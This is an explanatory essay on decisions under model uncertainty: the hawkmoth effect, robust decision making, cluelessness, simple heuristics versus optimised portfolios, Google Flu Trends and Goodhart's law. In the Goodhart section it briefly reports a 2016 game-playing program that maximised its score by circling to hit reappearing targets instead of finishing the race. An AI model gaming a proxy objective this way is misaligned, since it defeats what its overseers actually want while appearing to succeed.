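Better observations can even make his forecasts more misleading. In the logistic map, initial uncertainty about the population roughly doubles each week. If he knows the starting population only to within 1 percentage point, his forecast for week 8 covers almost the whole range, which makes it useless but does little harm. If he knows it to within a hundredth of a point, he will confidently forecast that the pond will be 45% full, give or take about 3 points, but it will actually be 35% full.

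### Betting on slightly wrong probabilities

The freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond's population four weeks ahead, when his forecasts still look close to the senior's. If he gives a range of populations a probability of 1 in 10, he pays £10 for every £1 bet on that range if the population falls within it.

Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know no more than the freshman does. Each bets a tenth of his money at a time, and they differ only in the odds they choose. One backs outcomes that the freshman rates above 50%, another backs those he rates between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the longest odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their starting money, and two are broke. Frigg and colleagues repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the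 last closed after 40.

The freshman's losses are so large because his mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose he gives an outcome a 1% chance when its true chance is 5%. He pays out £100 on one £1 bet in 20, so he loses an average of £4 per bet. If he makes the opposite mistake, giving a 5% chance to an outcome whose true chance is 1%, he gains an average of only 80p per bet.

One remedy is to stop offering long odds. If the freshman never pays more than £20 for a £1 bet, only two of the gamblers still beat him. A £10 limit reduces that to one, and a £5 limit to none. Frigg and colleagues call these sustainable odds. They compare a casino that offers them to a cooperative insurer, which wants to give its members good terms without going bankrupt.

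The numbers behind such odds are no longer probabilities. With the £5 limit, an outcome the freshman rates at 95% counts as 0.95, but the chance that it won't happen counts as 0.2 instead of 0.05, so the two add up to 1.15. Frigg and colleagues leave open how to choose an act from such numbers. The £5 limit also has no special justification, since they found it by testing several limits against the real pond. A forecaster can do that only if she sees enough outcomes before she has to commit.

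Frigg and colleagues see problems with dividing belief among many models, as a Bayesian might suggest the freshman should have done. They argue that nobody can list every possible model or find a natural way to spread probability over them, and that the true model might still be missing. The freshman also could not have repaired his own equation by adjusting the number 4, because no value would turn it into the true rule.

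### How common is the problem?

The pond example involves only one particular error, so Frigg and colleagues make a more general argument from structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations changes its paths only slightly. Stability is typical of continuous systems in two dimensions, but Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that it is not typical in general. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who bases quantitative predictions on a nonlinear model should first give a reason to think the model is stable. They call the ability of a small error in the equations to ruin a forecast the "hawkmoth effect", and they admit they have no rigorous proof that unstable systems usually produce probabilities as bad as the freshman's.

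Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, question an argument that casts doubt on a broad range of models and seems to be aimed mainly at climate science. The argument's scope matters, because doubting detailed forecasts is compatible with trusting broader ones. Frigg and colleagues criticise UKCP09, a British project that tried to forecast such things as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They say that their criticism casts no doubt on the reality or risks of man-made climate change, which basic physics and observation support.

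In the pond example, too, the freshman can say roughly how often the pond is nearly full, but not whether it will be nearly full in week 8. After 16 and 32 weeks, the apprentices' forecasts look similar again because both have spread out towards the population's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn that two similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

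Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes destroy its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they don't think anyone has shown that this is usual. The definition of stability supports their doubt. A system counts as unstable if even one kind of arbitrarily small change would substantially alter its paths, so most small errors might still be harmless. The definition also doesn't specify how soon the damage would appear, and damage that takes a thousand years to appear may not matter for a ten-day forecast.

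Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*. But they claim only that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit its ability to produce probabilities good enough for decisions. Part of the dispute may be about words, since Lam (2021) remarks in *Climate modelling and structural stability* that people use "hawkmoth effect" rather loosely.

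The pond example shows that a nearly correct equation can produce ruinous probabilities even with unlimited computing power and very good observations, but it doesn't show that most useful models behave this way. Finding out whether a particular model does requires comparing its forecasts with what happens.

### Why weather forecasts have improved

Weather forecasts have improved for decades, even though forecasters' equations are imperfect and the atmosphere is chaotic. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015), Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. They credited better physics and observations as well as faster computers.

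Machine learning has since added to these gains. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2025), Ilan Price, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model called GenCast on four decades of past weather. Its probability forecasts beat those of the best conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the Centre began running a learned model alongside its conventional one. Its announcement, *ECMWF's AI Forecasts Become Operational* (2025), reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, with about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

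These learned models contain no equations for the movement of air, but they still depend on known physics. The "past weather" they train on is a reconstruction that forecasters make by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Physics also helps with weather unlike any in the training data. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data. The model forecast ordinary weather as well as one trained on the full data, but it could not accurately forecast the most violent storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success forecasting them there because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

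*Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness. The European Centre's physics-based model had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind than several leading learned models. Someone who uses forecasts mainly to prepare for disasters may therefore care less about which model does best on most measures.

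The other advantage is rapid feedback. Forecasters restart their models with fresh observations several times a day, so errors in the equations have only days to grow. The freshman's forecasts also looked good at short range. Forecasters also soon learn whether each forecast was right, so they can see when events they rated at 10% are happening 20% of the time, and adjust. The freshman could have kept a similar record at his casino. Frigg and colleagues allow that correcting forecasts this way may work when a system keeps returning to similar states, but nobody can keep such a record for London's hottest day in 2080.

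### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A water agency deciding whether to build a reservoir can't wait fifty years to see which forecast was right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed another use of computing power for such decisions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their method, robust decision making, is meant for people who don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. The analyst starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail, instead of trying to predict one future.

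1. She lists the plans, the uncertain quantities and the ways in which they might affect one another.
2. The computer runs each plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. For each combination, she calculates every plan's regret, measured against the best plan on the list.
4. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most of the high-regret cases have in common, such as low rainfall together with a growing population.
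5. She changes the plan to cope with those conditions and tests it again.

Suppose the agency has three plans and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three possible futures. The table gives the value of each plan in millions of dollars. The expected values use the agency's guess that the chances of a wet, normal and dry future are 50%, 40% and 10%.

| Plan | Wet | Normal | Dry | Expected value | Worst regret |
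|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the river | 100 | 80 | −60 | 76 | 120 |
| Build a large reservoir | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Build a small reservoir, with room to expand | 75 | 70 | 30 | 68.5 | 30 |

Relying on the river has the highest expected value. But in a dry future it is worth −60, while the large reservoir is worth 60, so the river plan's worst regret is 120. The small reservoir isn't the best plan in any future, but it is never more than 30 below the best.

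The small reservoir has the lowest worst regret, but the agency doesn't have to choose it for that reason alone. It can ask how likely a dry future would have to be to justify giving up the river plan. If the other two futures keep their relative chances, the threshold is about 17%. People then only need to judge whether the chance of a dry future is above or below 17%. Those who disagree about whether it is 5% or 12% can agree to rely on the river, while someone who thinks it could be 30% has a good reason to object.

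Minimising the worst regret can give odd results when applied as a strict rule. Suppose an engineer proposes a desalination plant that is worth 130 in a dry future and nothing in the others. This increases the regret of every other plan in a dry future. The small reservoir's worst regret rises to 100 and the large reservoir's to 70, so the rule switches from the small reservoir to the large one because of a plant it doesn't recommend building.

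Lempert and David Groves studied a southern California water agency in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010). The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency then knew what to watch for. In its example about growth and pollution over a century, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* also favoured a plan that could change, which set pollution targets but relaxed them if they proved too expensive to meet.

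This search is a better use of computing power than the freshman's, because the agency doesn't have to trust any one run. But the computer can only search futures that the model can describe. If the model has no variable for groundwater contamination, none of the thousands of futures will include it. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, says that whatever a model leaves out doesn't widen its error bars. He repeats an old philosophical example about a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. The turkey grows more confident with each meal, so it is most confident just before the farmer kills it for a holiday.

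### Keeping options open

The small reservoir is attractive partly because the agency can enlarge it later. Litowitz and colleagues recommend this kind of flexibility when the model may be wrong. In their description, the next state of the world depends on the present state, the act someone takes and shocks that her model leaves out. She doesn't know the rule that governs these changes, and the rule may itself change. Some acts leave her with many reachable futures, while others commit her to a few. A firm that uses artificial intelligence to pursue one strategy aggressively may lose alternatives that no later calculation can restore. They therefore argue, without offering a proof, that a flexible act can be better than the one with the highest immediate payoff.

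The claim holds in simple cases. Suppose a fixed plan is worth 100 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a flexible plan is worth 90 if right and 60 if wrong. The flexible plan has the higher expected value if the model has more than a 1 in 7 chance of being wrong.

However, the figure of 60 assumes that the person will notice the mistake in time and know what to do about it. If she would notice only one time in ten, and otherwise get 0, the flexible plan is better only if the model has more than a 63% chance of being wrong. The option also has to suit the problem that arises. For example, room to enlarge a reservoir won't help much if the water turns out to be contaminated.

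Flexibility can even do harm when the person uses the same wrong model to decide how to use it. The official who considered only success rates of 40% and 90% chose the better policy at the start. She later drew the wrong conclusion from the data, but this did harm only because she was free to go back to the old policy. So keeping options open is good advice mainly for someone who has reason to expect that she will understand the situation better later.

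### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A person who wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, has an extreme version of this problem. Her acts may have many effects that nobody has ever thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, calls this "unawareness" and argues that it leaves her with no justified preference between any two acts. His argument has three premises.

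1. To prefer act A to act B on these impartial grounds, she needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences of both, would find A better. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough unless she has reason to think that it tracks this total.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that her idealised self would favour A, favour B or be indifferent.
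3. Her understanding of the consequences, over the whole future and the whole universe, really is that coarse.

Suppose a donation will save ten lives this year but will also have long-run effects on population, politics and technology. If the donor can defend any estimate of these effects between 1,000 lives lost and 1,000 lives saved, she can defend any total between −990 and +1,010. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni calls ranges like this unawareness-inclusive expected values. On his view, she can prefer one act to another only if it is better under every defensible way of estimating their effects. Saving an eleventh life this year wouldn't be enough for her to prefer donating to not donating, because the range would still include large losses.

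Many people respond that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and only the ten lives remain. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way the effects go is different from knowing that they balance. People also keep discovering considerations that change their view of whether an act does good or harm, and each discovery affects what they should expect from those still undiscovered. One reader remarked that this sounded like useful information about which way to adjust the estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine them.

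DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because someone can still act from honesty or compassion, which don't depend on adding up every consequence. He also doesn't think the argument applies to everyday choices, where people understand how their acts work and have a record of success in similar cases. Weather forecasters have the same two advantages, but he thinks people trying to improve the whole future have neither.

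In his reply, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell agrees that it is often very hard to know which act is best, but thinks it premature to conclude that nobody could form a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated. A fallibilist accepts that her judgement may be mistaken but still uses it while she keeps inquiring. Chappell also thinks that a particular probability may be the most reasonable one even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world than he is that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

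Chappell borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Someone can't decide between a holiday in the Alps and one at the beach, and an extra $20 for either wouldn't settle it. Two closed bags hold the tickets, one in each, and she doesn't know which is which. One bag also contains $20. She should take that bag, even though she knows that once she sees the tickets, she will again be unable to rank the options. Chappell argues that we should likewise save a life when we can, even if a better-informed version of ourselves couldn't compare the results.

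The example is convincing because she has no other information about the bags, so the money is the only reason to choose between them. The same reasoning applies to saving a life only if the unknown long-run effects also give no reason to favour either option. Chappell thinks this is true when we know nothing about those effects. He says that people have to make a judgement call when they can see several conflicting considerations.

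Chappell also proposes that acts that do visible good in the short run are more likely to do good than harm in the long run. One commenter objected that this would be only one consideration among many, and imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges, just as sincerely, that a nuclear war would be good on balance. Chappell answered that sceptics can question any belief in the same way, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. That is true, but people who rely on the past soon see whether it was a good guide, whereas they cannot check how today's good deeds turn out over a million years.

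### Can better knowledge escape the argument?

If nobody can compare acts now, it seems sensible to learn more first. Participants in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, debated this idea. One argued that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so it would be strange if trying to become less clueless were no better than acting at random. The best way to try would be to build up knowledge and resources quietly, with little direct effect on anyone else.

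The same participant admitted that the case was less obvious than it had seemed, because people who assign ranges of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence, as in the urn example. Bradley and Steele recommend a permissive rule that closely resembles DiGiovanni's test. That rule still allows a person to refuse free evidence, so it doesn't establish that learning is better than not learning.

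Research also takes people's time and money, and others can use its findings. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the argument still applies if we leave the problem to better-informed successors, because the effects of trying to help them are just as hard to compare. Another reader considered the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation, and doubted that these harms could outweigh the apparent benefits.

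A participant posed a more extreme choice between killing the 100 people most likely to reduce our uncertainty about the value of different acts and giving them $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. DiGiovanni agreed that giving them the money is better all things considered, but did not agree that an impartial comparison of all the consequences could justify that choice. He said he probably wouldn't be clueless in an imaginary case where someone is trapped in a box, but he couldn't think of a real case like it.

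When asked whether humans would always remain clueless, DiGiovanni said it was plausible that much more evidence and better models of the universe would make some comparisons possible, though both seem very hard to get. That is closer to Chappell's view than to the claim Chappell attacks, that no investigation could realistically help. They still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Chappell would act on his best judgement and revise it, while DiGiovanni thinks that, for now, an impartial concern for consequences gives no reason to prefer even research to doing nothing.

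## When does ignoring information give better decisions?

People who check predictions about the near future, such as next month, have often found that a simple rule that ignores most of the evidence predicts better than a method that uses all of it. Nobody can run such a check on a judgement about the next million years. The simple rule can predict better even when the other method's model is correct, because someone still has to estimate the model's numbers from limited data. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes a person who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight her probabilities imply, and many statistical methods don't do that.

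### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the doctor's patients go to one of two hospitals. Recovery takes 19 days on average at one and 21 at the other, and the standard deviation among patients is 6 days at both. She doesn't know these averages, but she has records of four patients from each hospital and wants to predict how long the next patient will take to recover. She can average the four records from that patient's hospital, or she can ignore the hospital and average all eight.

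Statisticians split the expected squared error of such a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

If she drew many samples of the same size and made a prediction from each, bias would be the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance would measure how widely the predictions scattered around that average. Noise is the variation among patients that no method could predict, here 6² = 36.

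Each hospital's separate average is unbiased, but it uses only four patients, so its variance is 36/4 = 9. The pooled average has an expected value of 20 days, which is wrong by one day at either hospital, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance, from eight patients, is only 36/8 = 4.5.

| Patients from each hospital | Error of separate averages | Error of one pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 1 + 4.5 + 36 = 41.5 |
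| 18 | 0 + 2 + 36 = 38 | 1 + 1 + 36 = 38 |
| 100 | 0 + 0.4 + 36 = 36.4 | 1 + 0.2 + 36 = 37.2 |

The hospitals differ, but with four patients from each, the doctor predicts better by ignoring the difference. She should use it once she has more than 18 from each.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree curves are more flexible and fitted the sampled days more closely, but a curve of degree 4 predicted new days best. The more flexible curves had also fitted random variation in the sample, which is called overfitting. The paper also shows that a misspecified model can predict better than one that contains the truth. When the true temperature pattern of an invented place was a curve of degree 3, a curve of degree 2, which cannot match that pattern,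 predicted better than one of degree 10, which can.

### Rules that use few cues

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules are often more accurate than complex ones, even when information and computing are free. Many psychologists and economists have assumed that people lose accuracy when they use rules of thumb to save effort.

Suppose someone has to say which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, given cues such as their writing scores. Multiple regression estimates the best weight for each cue from past cases. Tallying weights the cues equally and counts how many point to each school. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of how often each has been right on its own, and decides using the first one that distinguishes the two schools. To guess which of two German cities is larger, for example, it might pick the one with a football team in the top league and ignore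 the remaining cues.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods in 1999 on 20 sets of real data. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
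| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

The differences on new cases are small, but they surprised people. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the result usually said take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

Nick Chater and colleagues then compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem. The complex methods did better when trained on more than about 40% of the cities. Brighton pointed out that the test had included cities the methods had already seen, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

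Gigerenzer and Brighton trace this advantage to variance. The complex methods estimate how the cues depend on one another, and with few observations those estimates vary widely from sample to sample. When the researchers modified take-the-best to account for this dependence in ordering its cues, its accuracy fell to that of the complex methods. But this more thorough version predicted better than the original in an artificial environment where the cues were uncorrelated. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a rule's accuracy depends on the environment. Early studies suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are no more than about ten observations per cue.

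That conclusion is reasonable, but the person still has to choose a rule before she can benefit. She can test several rules on cases she has held back, as these researchers did, but with very little data the test is also noisy, and she may pick the wrong rule.

Someone can also predict less accurately and still make better decisions. *Compressed Environments* (Berg and Hoffrage, 2010) gives the example of wild mushrooms, where someone who throws away many safe ones will be wrong more often than a bolder eater but live longer. The paper also describes cues that, like the doctor's weaker test, predict something but never change the best choice. For example, a farmer can ignore spring weather that predicts a small harvest if it also predicts a price high enough to make up for it. Ignoring such a cue does no harm, but it improves decisions only for someone who is liable to make mistakes when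 using it.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide her money among assets to get the best trade-off between average return and variance. His solution requires the true average returns, variances and correlations, which investors have to estimate. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared optimised portfolios with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets and uses no data.

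They tested 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), describes them in detail. One model was Markowitz's original. Bayesian models pulled extreme estimates towards a common value or towards what an economic theory predicts. Some models ignored average returns and only minimised variance, some banned short selling (selling borrowed assets in the hope that their price will fall), and some mixed several portfolios. The data covered American sectors and industries, national stock markets, and portfolios of shares sorted by firm size and by book value relative to market price. Each month, the researchers used the previous 120 months of data to estimate each model's inputs, chose its portfolio, and recorded the portfolio's return over the next month.

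The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Equal shares | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, using past data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| American industries | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| National stock markets | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

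Markowitz's method did far better than splitting money equally across assets when it could use the returns it was judged on, but it did worse on every data set when it could use only earlier returns. None of the 14 models consistently beat the equal split, though some did on particular data sets. In one case, a portfolio that minimised variance without short selling had a Sharpe ratio of 0.36, against 0.18 for the equal split.

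A small error in an estimated return can make mean-variance optimization produce an extreme portfolio. In one example, two assets each have a true average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimized portfolio has 635% of her money in that asset and a short position worth 535% of her money in the other.

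DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the method would need. If only the average returns are unknown, it beats equal shares on average when

S² − E² > N/M,

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, E is that of equal shares, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side is the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side is the loss from having to estimate N averages from M months. With values based on the American stock market, S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, so the left side is 0.0081. An investor with 25 assets then needs about 3,100 months of data, or more than 250 years, and one with 50 assets needs twice as much. Allowing for unknown variances and correlations as well, the researchers put the requirement at more than 3,000 and 6,000 months. Investors typically use 60 or 120.

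Gigerenzer has popularised the second figure as "five hundred years", but it is very sensitive to S and E. If the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and an equal-shares portfolio had one of 0.20, a little over 200 months of data would be enough for 25 assets.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor results of optimised portfolios to inputs estimated from short samples. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, recounts their example from February 2009, when the past five years showed a return of −5.66% on large American shares and about 3% on bonds. No investor would use those figures as a forecast, because they would give her no reason to hold shares. Kritzman and colleagues used cruder but more plausible inputs. According to Turkington's summary in Benefits Canada, they either assumed nothing about expected returns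 and minimised variance, or used average returns over long periods such as 50 years. They built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 data sets, and the optimised ones usually beat equally weighted ones.

The two sides partly agree. Kritzman and colleagues did better partly by ignoring recent average returns, and DeMiguel and colleagues had found that errors in those averages caused most of the poor performance. They also suggested that it may be best to ignore the averages and use only the correlations, but this had mixed results in their own tests. Minimising variance raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.16 to 0.28 on one set of shares sorted by size and value, and lowered it from 0.19 to 0.08 on American sectors.

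Kritzman and colleagues, restating their case in 2025, go too far when they say that claiming equal weighting beats optimisation implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. The doctor with four patients from each hospital did better to ignore a real difference, even though it would have been useful to her if she had known its size.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that optimisation pays for investors with even modest forecasting ability. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that optimisation did not systematically beat equal shares, even when they changed the length of the price history. Collins also cites Hsu and colleagues (2018), who found that most reported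 wins for optimisation disappear after correcting for data snooping, such as trying many methods and publishing the successful ones. Collins doubts that past prices can decide the question, because researchers have already seen them.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive a week or two late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends to estimate the current share from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together matched them best. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues reported in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (2009) that the estimates followed the official figures closely.

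In the summer of 2009, Google Flu Trends underestimated the spread of swine flu, and Google revised it. Lazer wrote that the revised system overestimated flu by wide margins for three years, then overshot the peak of the 2012–13 winter by 130%. Google closed it in 2015.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives two main explanations for Google Flu Trends' errors. One is "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge collection of data can replace traditional measurement. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 past observations. If each irrelevant term had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the flu's past rise and fall, about 50 would match. Google's engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu.

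The other explanation was that Google kept changing its search service. For example, when it began to suggest related searches, people could search for flu terms more often even if no more of them were ill. Collecting more searches would not have corrected this, just as more responses did not correct the Facebook survey of vaccination.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) later tested about the simplest forecast possible, that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the most recent week's. It was more accurate than Flu Trends. The comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015 and included all three of Google's updates, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*.

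This example supports ignoring information less than it seems to. The simple rule ignores the searches but uses the latest count of doctor visits, which Flu Trends didn't use until its final version, for the 2014–15 season. Lazer and colleagues had found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures, and recalibrating it regularly, gave better estimates than either source alone. So the searches did contain useful information, and Google's mistake was to rely on them alone for so long.

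Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, suggests that the simple rule may have forecast better because it adapts quickly. It starts again from the latest figure each week, so its errors don't persist for long, while a fixed formula can repeat the same error all winter. A complicated method could also adapt. However, the simple rule is always late when an epidemic starts to grow or shrink. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a version of the rule that assumes the latest trend will continue.

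### Giving evidence little weight instead of none

In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offer a more general reply to the case for simple rules. A Bayesian weighting several cues starts with prior beliefs about the weights. If those beliefs are very weak, she gets ordinary regression. If she is sure which way each cue points and believes more and more strongly that all the weights are alike, her method turns into tallying. A different prior, about how the cues depend on one another, leads in the same way to take-the-best.

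Parpart and colleagues proved that inference with these priors reduces to the simple rules when the priors become infinitely strong. A range of methods between these rules and regression gives the data some influence, and a method from the middle of that range did best in all their simulations. They conclude that throwing information away is never best when computation is not a constraint.

The doctor can do something similar with her hospitals by starting from the pooled average and moving only part of the way towards the average for the patient's own hospital. With 18 patients from each hospital, ignoring the difference between the hospitals and trusting it fully both give an error of 38. Moving halfway gives a lower error of 0.25 + 1.25 + 36 = 37.5.

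But with only four patients from each, moving halfway gives an error of about 41.9, slightly worse than the 41.5 she gets by ignoring the hospitals. Moving 18% of the way gives the lowest error, 41.3, but to calculate that 18% she would have to know how much the hospitals really differ. Advocates of simple rules can therefore say that ignoring a weak cue loses very little and avoids the risk of giving it too much weight. Several of the Bayesian portfolios made that mistake by pulling the estimates in the right direction but not nearly far enough, and they still did worse than equal shares.

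Parpart and colleagues have the better explanation, that simple rules work because their built-in assumptions happen to suit the environment. In practice, someone with little data and no good way to choose a prior may still do best with the simple rule.

Very large learned models often predict well despite having enormous numbers of adjustable parameters, which seems at first to contradict all this. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how a model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error first falls and then rises, as it did with the temperature curves, and peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example. If the model grows further, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Beyond the peak, many parameter settings fit the training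 data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find one that gives a smooth fit.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory can account for this. A very flexible model can still predict well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with each higher power. It can fit pure noise exactly, but it also gives sensible results for both simple and complicated patterns. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to variance. Like Parpart and colleagues, Wilson favors discouraging complicated solutions rather than forbidding them.

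A large model can even help when data are scarce. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network on millions of artificial data sets, so it had learned common patterns in tables before it received a real one. It outperformed earlier methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

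This result weakens the old advice to use a small model for a small data set. The trade-off remains, though, because the network controls variance with a prior that comes from its artificial training data. If a real problem is unlike anything in that data, the prior can lead to wrong predictions. A large model trained on last year's searches would still make wrong predictions if the search service changed this year.

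### Confidence that outruns accuracy

More information can also make people more confident without improving their predictions. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Between the first and last instalments, their average accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, where guessing would have given 20%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Paul Slovic found much the same in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predicted races from 5, 10, 20 and 40 items of information. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five items, but with 40 they were much more confident and no more accurate.

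Both studies are small, but the rise in confidence they found can make a decision worse even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a clinician will start a risky treatment only if she is at least half sure of her diagnosis. If she resembled Oskamp's average judge, she would withhold the treatment after the first instalment and start it after the last, when her diagnosis would have a 28% chance of being right.

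## What does harder optimisation do when the objective is a proxy?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Suppose prices have long risen and fallen with the amount of money in certain bank accounts. If the government limits those accounts, people can move their money elsewhere, and the amount left in the accounts stops predicting prices. Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

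Litowitz and colleagues describe a 2016 program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored more than it could have by finishing.

A measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it, as happened with the search terms that matched past flu figures only by luck. Drug trials, hospital algorithms and economic planners also use proxies. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how misleading a proxy becomes when it is optimised harder, or whether pursuing it does harm. Both depend on the kind of errors in the proxy.

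### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose the official from the earlier sections uses a computer to draft many versions of her training course. She wants the version that will raise earnings most, but she can't wait years to find out. So she runs a short pilot of each version and picks the one whose students score highest on a test.

Suppose each version's true benefit, relative to the average version, is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The test score is that benefit plus an independent normal error, also with a variance of 1.

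1. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41.
2. The highest of 10 normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 values it is 3.24, and for a million it is 4.86. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's average score.
3. A version can score highly because it is good or because it was lucky. With equal variances, the two contribute equally on average, so the winner's expected benefit is half its score.

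| Versions tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

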